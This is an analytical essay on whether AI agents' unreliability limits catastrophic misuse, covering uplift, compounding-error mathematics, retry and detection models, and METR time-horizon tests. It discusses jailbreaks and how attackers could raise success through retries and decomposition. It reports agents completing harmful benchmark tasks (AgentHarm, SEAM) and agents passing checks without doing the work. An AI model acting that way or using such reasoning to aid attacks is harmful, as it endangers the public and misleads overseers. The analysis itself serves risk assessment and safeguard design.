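# Does the unreliability of AI agents limit catastrophic misuse?

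## Information uplift, execution uplift and the argument from unreliability

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes many actions in sequence without a person approving each one. Agents write and run software, browse the web and operate computers. They also make mistakes, and on a long task one small mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. Many researchers and governments worry about catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause very large harm, such as mass casualties or the disabling of critical infrastructure. Some people think an attacker gains more from a model's knowledge than from the work it can do, because agents fail too often at complicated tasks. Others reply that these failures are quickly becoming rarer and that an attacker can tolerate many of them.

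### Models that advise and models that act

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. Someone who asks a chatbot how to repair a boiler gets instructions but has to do the repair themselves. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that carries out its output. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the job is done or the run fails. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the move from producing output to taking action is a "qualitative step change" in both opportunities and risks.

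The change from advice to action affects errors as well as abilities. A person who reads a model's advice may notice a mistake before acting on it, whereas an agent's mistake has usually taken effect before anyone reads about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that agents carry heightened reliability risks because people have fewer chances to step in. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. By that definition, an agent is more dangerous when it works reliably for an attacker.

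Companies that offer models to the public add safeguards to prevent or limit harmful help. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor for suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces sometimes works. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they judge that success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even easier to misuse because users can remove the safeguards and run the models unmonitored. The dispute about unreliability is therefore about how much a model's help is worth once it complies.

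### Measuring what AI adds

Setting up an office computer network is a harmless example of a project whose steps depend on one another. Suppose the office manager of a forty-person company has to do it with no technical training. She must choose equipment, plan which device gets which address, configure the router, create accounts, separate the guests' wireless from the staff's and arrange backups. If she gives the file server the wrong address, every laptop she sets up afterwards will fail to connect to it.

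She could do this with the internet alone, reading manuals and forum posts. She could do it with AI advice, asking a model what to buy and type, then doing both herself. Or she could plug in the cables, give an agent the administrator's password, tell it to have the office online by Monday, and go home.

Information uplift is the increase in her chance of completing the project when AI advises her and she does the work, compared with using ordinary resources such as the internet. Execution uplift is the increase over the same baseline when an agent carries out the steps itself. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 such managers succeed with the internet, 50 with advice and 35 with an agent. Information uplift is then 30 percentage points and execution uplift is 15. The sceptics claim that an agent likewise helps with complex harmful projects, but less than advice does.

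Under these definitions, the baseline already includes everything a determined person can find online, so a model that only repeats it provides no uplift. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe "uplift studies" as comparisons between people with access to an AI model and people with, for instance, only internet access. The definitions also refer to the whole project's chance of success. If the manager can wipe the router and let the agent start again on Tuesday, and again on Wednesday, all three attempts count towards that chance.

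In a mixed case, which may be the most realistic, the manager stays in the office and watches the agent work. The agent gives two printers the same address, so neither prints, and it begins reinstalling printer software, which has nothing to do with the fault. She notices the duplicate address and tells the agent, which then carries on with the job. Perhaps 70 managers in a hundred would succeed this way. The agent did nearly all the work but relied on the manager to fix the fault, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the agent would have done alone.

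According to Bengio and colleagues, people usually set the strategy in AI-assisted cyberattacks, divide the operation into manageable parts and intervene when the AI goes wrong. They cite an AI developer's November 2025 report of an intruder who automated 80–90% of the effort and left the critical decisions to people. Comparing pure advice with pure delegation can miss this, since a sensible attacker would use both. How much the combination helps depends on the attacker's skill, though. A manager who cannot read a table of addresses will not find the duplicate, and a novice attempting something harder will likewise miss the AI's mistakes. Experts still disagree about whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make skilled people more efficient or enable unskilled people to cause harm.

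### The argument from unreliability

The sceptical case has four premises, the last of which often goes unstated:

1. A complex harmful project has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.
2. An agent has some chance of going wrong at each step.
3. Agents recover badly: they often fail to notice that a step has failed, or to repair it before the whole attempt is lost.
4. A person working from advice catches and repairs more of the mistakes.

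It follows that handing the project to an agent adds less to the chance of success than taking advice does.

Error compounding is the fall in an agent's chance of finishing a task as more steps must all go right. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is only about 36%. This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. An agent that made the same errors but repaired them would finish far more often, so the ability to recover is very important. Long-horizon coherence, which means keeping to the goal, the plan and the established facts through a long series of actions, also matters. An agent that loses the address plan halfway through setting up a building's network will configure the second floor wrongly even if it types every command correctly.

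Official assessors have given these premises a fair amount of support. Bengio and colleagues found that agents often lose track of their progress on longer tasks, and that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task. In cyber operations, they report that agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation and fail to recover from simple errors without human help. They conclude that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", and they knew of no report of a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the real world. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so it is old for this field. In July 2026, the United Nations panel still listed complex or multi-step projects among AI's limitations, along with reliability and work with physical systems.

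The premise about people catching mistakes is the one I would expect to vary most from project to project.

Models' advice is also unreliable, because they still invent facts, and a beginner may follow a wrong instruction as faithfully as a right one. The sceptical argument works only if an error in advice sets the user back less than an error in execution. That is plausible when the error has an obvious symptom, such as a printer that will not print, but much less plausible when the symptom appears weeks later and only a specialist would recognise it.

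Even an agent that makes no errors can fall short, because most agents cannot do physical work. For biological and chemical weapons, some experts stress the difficulty of getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. A person with good advice can at least attempt these steps, while an agent confined to a computer mostly cannot, although Bengio and colleagues note that some agents now operate laboratory equipment. A finding that agents add little in a laboratory may therefore reflect this physical limit, which better reliability alone would not remove.

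### The argument from growth and repeated attempts

The opposing case also rests on premises that evidence can check:

1. The length of task that agents can complete is growing fast.
2. An attacker needs only one success.
3. Failed attempts cost the attacker little, so many of them are acceptable.

If all three hold, unreliability is a weak barrier to catastrophic misuse now and will weaken each year, and execution uplift may match or overtake information uplift.

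The usual measure of growth in agents' abilities is the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time for software tasks at about seven months, and the United Nations panel later gave a range of four to seven months. No developer keeps agents unreliable as a safeguard, and all have strong commercial reasons to make them more reliable, because the errors that would frustrate an attacker also frustrate paying customers.

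An attacker who needs only one success can use an agent that fails two times in three, but a company will not entrust its network to one. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because the tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, while attackers don't have this constraint.

Repeated attempts are less useful when failure has serious consequences. Wiping a router and starting again takes an afternoon, but a failed intrusion may alert the people defending the network, and a failed laboratory procedure may use up material that is hard to replace. Repetition also helps less if the agent goes wrong in the same place every time. The attacker also needs a quick and dependable way to tell whether an attempt or a step has worked; without one, a success among a hundred attempts may be impossible to pick out. The growth premise has a gap too,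 because the trend comes largely from software tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far progress will carry over to fields with less training data, where performance is harder to assess.

Both arguments can be partly right. An agent may fail at most attempts and still give a patient attacker a good chance over the whole project. The disagreement is about how often errors go unrepaired, how much each failure sets the attacker back, and how quickly both are changing.

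Different kinds of evidence reach different parts of this disagreement:

| Evidence | What it can test |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematical models | How quickly success falls with the number of steps, and how much repetition restores. A key quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task given none so far |
| Controlled tests of agents | Whether task length is growing, whether agents recover, and whether repeated runs fail in the same way |
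| Records of ordinary work | Whether error rates from tests hold up in messier conditions |
| Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack can run from start to finish | Whether agents can link many dependent steps in a harmful project, and what each attempt costs |
| Laboratory trials with people | How much advice adds, whether people catch its errors, and how far they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions convey poorly |
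| Earlier attacks by humans | Whether harmful projects really have many fragile steps, and how much failure attackers can survive |
| Recorded misuse of agents | Whether attackers delegate in practice, and how often they have to step in |

No single piece of this evidence settles the question. Most cyber evaluations test isolated skills instead of a complete attack, and they can understate the danger by counting a run as a failure even when a person could easily have helped the agent. Records of misuse have a different bias because they include only detected cases.

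### Why the answer matters for safeguards

If agents add little beyond advice, the danger is mainly in the answers a model gives, and a company that reliably filters out the worst ones has dealt with most of the problem. If agents add a great deal, there may be no single answer to block. An intruder's agent creates accounts, changes firewall rules and copies files to other machines, but an office manager's agent has to do these things too. The harm depends on the sequence of actions and its purpose, so long agent sessions would need their own protections, such as monitoring of the whole run, limits on which tools an agent can use, and human approval for certain actions.

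Some evidence suggests that an AI agent may refuse to discuss a harmful action but still take it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that refuses to write malicious software with an agent that refuses to describe such software but will run a command that downloads and starts it. It cites results from AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks with tools and no jailbreak, and 73% with general-purpose jailbreak templates. GPT-4o is now an old model, and completing a test task falls far short of completing a catastrophic project.

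*SEAM* (2026) found a related gap in agents that operate a computer through its screens, using tasks in which a fact about a person made an action harmful. When the fact was on a page the agent had to pass through, agents running DeepSeek models always reached that page before the decision, but 39–87% of runs still ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact appeared. Even when the user stated the harm at the start, no agent refused on the instruction alone, and those that stopped did so after opening the relevant pages. Checking only the opening request would be a poor substitute for monitoring the whole session.

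Other authors are more willing to treat execution as the larger change. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) argues that agents that can go from gathering information to delivering an attack significantly lower the barrier to cybercrime, unlike models that only generate malicious text. This claim about what agents can do doesn't address the sceptics' objection, which is about how often they succeed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies offensive cyber operations as the main current concern when malicious people deploy agents, and discusses the hijacking of other people's agents separately. Hijacking would call for session protection even if the sceptics were right about deliberate delegation, because the attacker exploits access the agent already has.

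Both kinds of protection have drawbacks. Filters need extra computing power, and restrictions broad enough to stop every intruder would also stop people who test and repair networks for a living. The United Nations (2026) released its panel's assessment on 1 July, and the announcement included a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Open-weight models make these trade-offs harder, because an attacker who runs one on private machines escapes both the company's filters and its monitoring. For that attacker, the agent's errors may be among the few remaining obstacles on the AI side.

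## The mathematics of compounding errors and repeated attempts

If a project has n steps that must all succeed, and each has the same probability p of succeeding regardless of what happened before it, the chance of finishing is p^n. A hundred steps at 99% each give a 37% chance, and so do a thousand steps at 99.9%. The chance of finishing falls to s when the project has ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, it falls to 50% at about 7 steps, compared with 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

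*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this calculation to argue that tests of short tasks hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent complete ten times as many steps. The formula therefore supports both sides of the dispute, because it explains why a small error rate ruins a long project and why that obstacle can shrink quickly.

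Repairing errors raises p, the chance that each step succeeds. If a share e of steps go wrong and someone repairs a share r of those in time, p becomes 1 − e(1 − r). Without repairs, the earlier agent, which gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, finishes the task 36% of the time. An office manager working from advice might get 10% of the steps wrong but repair four in five of those errors, and she would finish 67% of the time. The sceptical argument can therefore hold even when the person makes more errors than the agent. But an agent that learned to repair 60% of its own errors would match her success rate.

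Real agents don't have a constant p. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which word to look up at every turn, and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when answering without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes, because accuracy on later turns fell when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. These were 2025 models, so the exact numbers matter less now than the finding that one error can make another more likely.

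### A constant hazard rate

Steps are hard to count in real work, since "configure the router" could be one step or fifty. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring tasks by how long they take a human. He used results from METR, which measures agents' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant, meaning that each minute of human working time in a task carries the same risk of failure.

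The chance of getting through a stretch of work then depends only on its length, and doubling the length squares the chance. Write T50 for the 50% time horizon. The chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. It gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) = 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693.

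Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a longest horizon of about 27 hours for a public model in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with that horizon would complete 80% of tasks lasting 8.7 hours, but it would complete 99% only of tasks lasting about 23 minutes. It would finish a 40-hour task, a working week for a person, about 36% of the time, and a 400-hour task about 0.0035% of the time, or once in 29,000 attempts.

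If that last figure were right, it would strongly support the sceptics. Ten weeks is not a long project for someone planning a catastrophe, and an agent working alone would almost never complete one.

Ord's evidence was suggestive, as he acknowledged. His curve fitted the results about as well overall as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the data were. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

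In METR's tests, people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard rate predicts about 0.4% at twelve hours, because the chance of success is squared each time the task doubles in length. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, which comes from halving the chance instead, so people beat the model by more than he thought. They may have been better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the human curve may flatten because it pools people of different ability. The weaker ones fail on shorter tasks while the stronger ones keep succeeding on longer ones, which flattens the pooled curve even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

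### A declining hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. In the same notation it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

The extra number k describes how the hazard rate changes during a task. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

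Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis because of this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He summarised the values as clustering around 0.6 for AI models, with 0.37 for humans, while Hamilton placed the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. With a half-life of an hour and a half, the human value predicts 22% success at twelve hours, which roughly matches what METR observed.

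The effect on a 27-hour agent depends heavily on k, which here is an illustration and not a measurement of any current model:

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 36% | 37% | 42% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.0035% | 0.04% | 3% |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

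A declining hazard rate means that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than Ord first thought. This helps an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, but it hurts a company that needs near-perfect work, because the tasks it can safely hand over become very short.

METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. Ord reports that Hamilton found it fitted slightly better than the Weibull. If its slope matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, an agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon would complete a 400-hour task about 6% of the time. So curves that agree well on tasks near the 50% horizon predict success rates from 0.0035% to 6% on a task fifteen times as long. The curves also differ on short tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers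 the Weibull but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Improvement over time has mostly stretched the curve without changing its shape. Hamilton's k barely changed between older and newer models. In the web version of his half-life paper, Ord points out that cutting the hazard rate by some factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve. So on any of these curves, a little under four doublings of a 27-hour horizon would raise success on 400-hour tasks to 50%. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord put that lag at about four years when the doubling time was seven months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, the lag would be just under two years.

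### Why 400 hours is a guess

All these curves use human time as an imperfect stand-in for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve fitted to shorter tasks cannot show whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between 27 and 400 hours.

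The horizon estimate may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes however the human completion times are treated, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It checked METR's main chart, not the 27-hour result specifically. An error of that size would put the 27-hour agent's horizon between 12 and 62 hours and, with k = 0.6, its success rate on a 400-hour task between 0.3% and 12%.

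A declining hazard also has two possible explanations. An agent that gets through the early stages may have understood the task and so make fewer fatal errors afterwards. Or tasks of the same length may vary widely in how hard they are for the agent. Ord raised this second possibility in a footnote to his first paper, noting that averaging many constant-hazard curves with different half-lives produces a curve whose hazard declines. In that case, a 3% success rate on 400-hour tasks may mean that the agent succeeds fairly often on a few of them and almost never on the rest. An attacker has one particular project in mind, and the average could greatly overstate or understate the agent's chance of completing it.

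Failures also need not arrive at a steady or smoothly declining rate. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They point to long runs in which an agent either does well or derails completely and rarely recovers, with no reliable way to predict which. The average success rate is a poor guide to how any one of these runs will go, but a supervisor can abandon a derailed run and start a new one.

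### Starting again and retrying stages

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then all m attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^m, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For example, an agent that fails two times in three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The choice of hazard curve greatly changes how many attempts an attacker would need. If each attempt at a 400-hour task has a 3% chance of success, 23 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.0035%, it takes about 20,000. An attacker could afford 23 attempts, perhaps running them in parallel, but 20,000 would be very expensive and produce a great many results to sort through.

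Starting from scratch after an error also discards the stages that succeeded. Suppose that setting up the office network has ten stages and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It gets all ten right 11% of the time, and three attempts at the whole job raise the chance of at least one full success to 29%. If the manager can tell whether each stage has worked, and lets the agent try each one up to three times, a stage fails only if all three tries fail. That happens 0.8% of the time, so all ten stages succeed 92% of the time.

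Repeating each stage until it works also saves effort, taking 12.5 stage-attempts on average. Going back to the beginning after every failed stage takes about 42. If nobody can detect a failure until the last stage is finished, the average is about 93.

The 92% figure assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only three in four, and the rest pass unnoticed into the finished network, the chance that all ten stages are right falls to 53%. With no checks it is 11%, because the manager cannot tell which stages to repeat. The chance of success therefore depends as much on how easily an agent's errors can be detected as on how many it makes.

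Dividing a long task into parts can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing it. Under a constant hazard, a 27-hour agent has a 0.0035% chance of completing 400 hours of work in a single attempt. If the work splits cleanly into ten 40-hour parts, with a dependable check after each and up to ten tries per part, the chance is about 89%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* allows for such division by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has been tried.

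*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this idea to a task of a million steps. Without any repair, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of finishing. The researchers split the task into the smallest possible pieces so that a model could handle one step at a time and errors could be corrected locally. This works when the pieces are known in advance and can be handled separately. A project whose plan changes along the way is much harder to divide, and someone has to be competent enough to choose the stages and the checks.

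A retry should also begin from a clean state. Earlier mistakes that remain in the record a model reads can make new ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found for models that answered without reasoning. Similarly, three tries at the router improve the odds less than the formula suggests if each leaves behind settings that interfere with the next.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

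Researchers have two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k is q^k. At q = 50% and k = 5, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is 3%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. The older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from many versions, but an airline needs its agent to handle every booking correctly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a low pass^k alongside a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

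The two measures can give very different impressions of the same results. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs. The estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, because eight of those runs picked at random have a one in 45 chance of all being successes. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the runs must include a success. Ten runs are too few to trust the 2.2%, though. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its runs were independent, pass^8 would be about 17%. Either figure would alarm a business that needs every run to succeed, but would hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one success.

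This difference is the best argument that unreliability hampers honest users more than malicious ones. The business wants its agent to succeed with every customer (pass^k), while the attacker may need only one success against a single target (pass@k). But a company that asks an agent for a computer program can also rely on pass@k if it has good tests. And an attacker whose plan requires five agents to do their parts correctly at the same moment needs pass^k, at least for that part of the plan.

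### When attempts fail for the same reason

Repeated attempts by one model at the same project share the model's training and its gaps, and usually the instructions and tools as well. If the agent acts on a false assumption about an office router in one attempt, it will probably do so again in the next.

METR's results for GPT-5 give some evidence of how much less repeated attempts help when runs are not independent. The agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50%, so if every run were independent, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. If instead the agent has an even chance on each run of the mixed tasks, five attempts produce a success on only about 66% of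 all the tasks, and further attempts can never raise this above 67%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer agents may not divide in the same proportions.

An agent that failed every run of a task may still be able to do it. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all six slightly more than half the time. An attacker who makes twenty or thirty attempts may therefore succeed at some of the third of tasks that the agent always failed. On the others, more attempts won't help because the agent lacks something it needs.

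*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that whenever attempts share a hidden condition that affects their chance of success, pass@k is lower and pass^k is higher than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In the GPT-5 example, pass^5 rises from 3% to about 34%. Shared causes of failure therefore help the business, which learns which tasks it can rely on, and hurt the attacker, whose extra attempts repeat the same mistake. The proof also implies that if all-success streaks turn up much more often than they would in independent runs, the runs share such a condition.

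An attacker whose attempts keep failing can try switching models, rewriting the instructions or proposing a different plan. How well this works depends on whether the models have the same gap. Different companies' models are trained on much of the same public material, so I would not assume that two of them fail independently.

### Detection and irreversible errors

So far a failed attempt has cost only time. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt there is a chance d that someone notices and stops the attacker for good. Every round can now end in three ways. The attempt succeeds, with probability q; it fails and the attacker is stopped, with probability (1 − q)d; or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the series, so the chance of eventual success, with no limit on the number of attempts, is

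q / (q + (1 − q)d).

With q = 10%, an invented figure and not a measured rate for any attack, eventual success is about 92% if d is 1%, and 27% if d is 30%. The table extends this to less and more reliable agents:

| Chance of being stopped after a failure | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 30% | 3% | 27% | 77% |

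When the chance of success per attempt (q) and the chance of being stopped (d) are both small, an attacker's overall chance of success depends roughly on their ratio. If the two are equal, the attacker has about an even chance of eventually succeeding. The claim that attackers can tolerate failure is therefore nearly right where nobody is watching and mostly wrong where failures attract attention. If q is 10% and d is 30%, an agent makes fewer than three attempts on average before it succeeds or is stopped, so a willingness to keep trying helps little.

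The agent's reliability matters more when monitoring is good. At d = 1%, raising q from 10% to 50% increases the chance of eventual success only from 92% to 99%. At d = 30%, the same improvement increases it from 27% to 77%. A defender who relies on catching failed attempts therefore loses much of this protection as agents improve, because fewer attempts fail.

The formula's simplifications can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. It treats d as fixed, but a first failure may alert the defenders and raise d for the second. It also assumes that a successful attempt can't be interrupted, though someone might notice in time to limit the damage. On the other hand, "stopped for good" is too strong if a company only closes an account and the attacker opens another. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the target can fail there as often as necessary, and d applies only once the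 real attempt begins. Human attackers have also sometimes survived repeated failures for reasons that had little to do with their skill.

Irreversible errors can be modelled in the same way as detection, with d as the chance that a failure is irreversible. For example, if an agent setting up the office network erases the only copy of the company's files, no further attempt will recover them. If the agent has an 80% chance of success per attempt at each of the ten stages, with unlimited retries, but one failure in four is irreversible, its chance of completing all ten is 55%. That is well below the near-certainty that unlimited retries would bring if every error were reversible, but five times the 11% chance with no retries. Scarce supplies can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt at a stage uses up one of only three available items, m is three, however long the attacker is willing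 to keep trying.

Many errors made on a computer are easy to undo by restoring a saved copy. Physical work offers fewer easy ways to undo errors, and its results may take longer to appear. This is one reason to expect retries to help most with the purely digital parts of a harmful project.

### A person who repairs a few steps

A little human help can change these results substantially. In the earlier example of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 74% if a person can repair any one failed step, and to 92% if they can repair any two. The agent still averages one error per run, and the person does at most a tenth of the steps.

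The stages are rarely so equal in difficulty, which can make the help even more valuable. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine stages of a project, but only 30% of the time at the tenth. The agent alone finishes the project 27% of the time, and retrying may not help if it fails the tenth stage for the same reason each time. If someone else can do that stage dependably, the project succeeds 91% of the time.

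In such a case, the agent's overall failure rate is a poor guide to how much it helps an expert, though it may be a good guide for a novice. If the office manager does not understand the difficult stage, the chance stays at 27% even with her involved.

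## Tests of how long a task agents can finish

The horizon figures in those calculations come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit. Its tests are the main evidence that agents can finish longer and longer tasks, which is the first premise of the argument that unreliability is a weak barrier. How well the tests support that premise depends on which tasks METR uses and how it determines their length.

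### From human working time to an agent's horizon

METR first measures how long people take to finish each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

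Agents then attempt each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text they can process. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded, but METR's staff also review suspicious attempts, because agents sometimes pass the check without doing the work.

From these results METR fits a log-logistic curve for each agent, which predicts the odds of success on a task that takes a human time t:

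odds = (T50/t)^b.

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T50, the 50% horizon, the odds of success are even. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is T50 / 4^(1/b). METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, which implies a b of about 0.86. An agent with that curve succeeds a little under two thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, and a little over a third of the time on tasks twice as long as that horizon.

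A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an attacker who has a good way to check can find out fairly soon whether an attempt has worked.

The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than the 50% horizon. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

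An attacker who can make many attempts might care more about the 20% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 20% of the time. On METR's curve, the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same as the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have a 20% horizon of about 135 hours, or more than three working weeks. But that figure comes from the curve's shape, and tasks of that length are the hardest to build and time.

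### Growth from one hour to 27

The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks from two existing collections of research and software tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of 66 shorter tasks written for the paper. The best agent had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, the earliest model in the comparison, from 2019, had a horizon of perhaps a second or two. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

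METR revised the tests in January 2026 because few tasks were left that the best agents failed. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The new tasks changed some results considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, recent growth looked faster:

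| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row matches partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different things. But the doubling time is shorter for more recent models in both columns.

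The revised tests also soon became inadequate for the most capable models. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributed the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks, many of which had human completion times that were only guesses. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

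METR's November 2026 update therefore added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. The 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported come from the tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the best public model can do tasks that take people about five and a half hours with 80% reliability.

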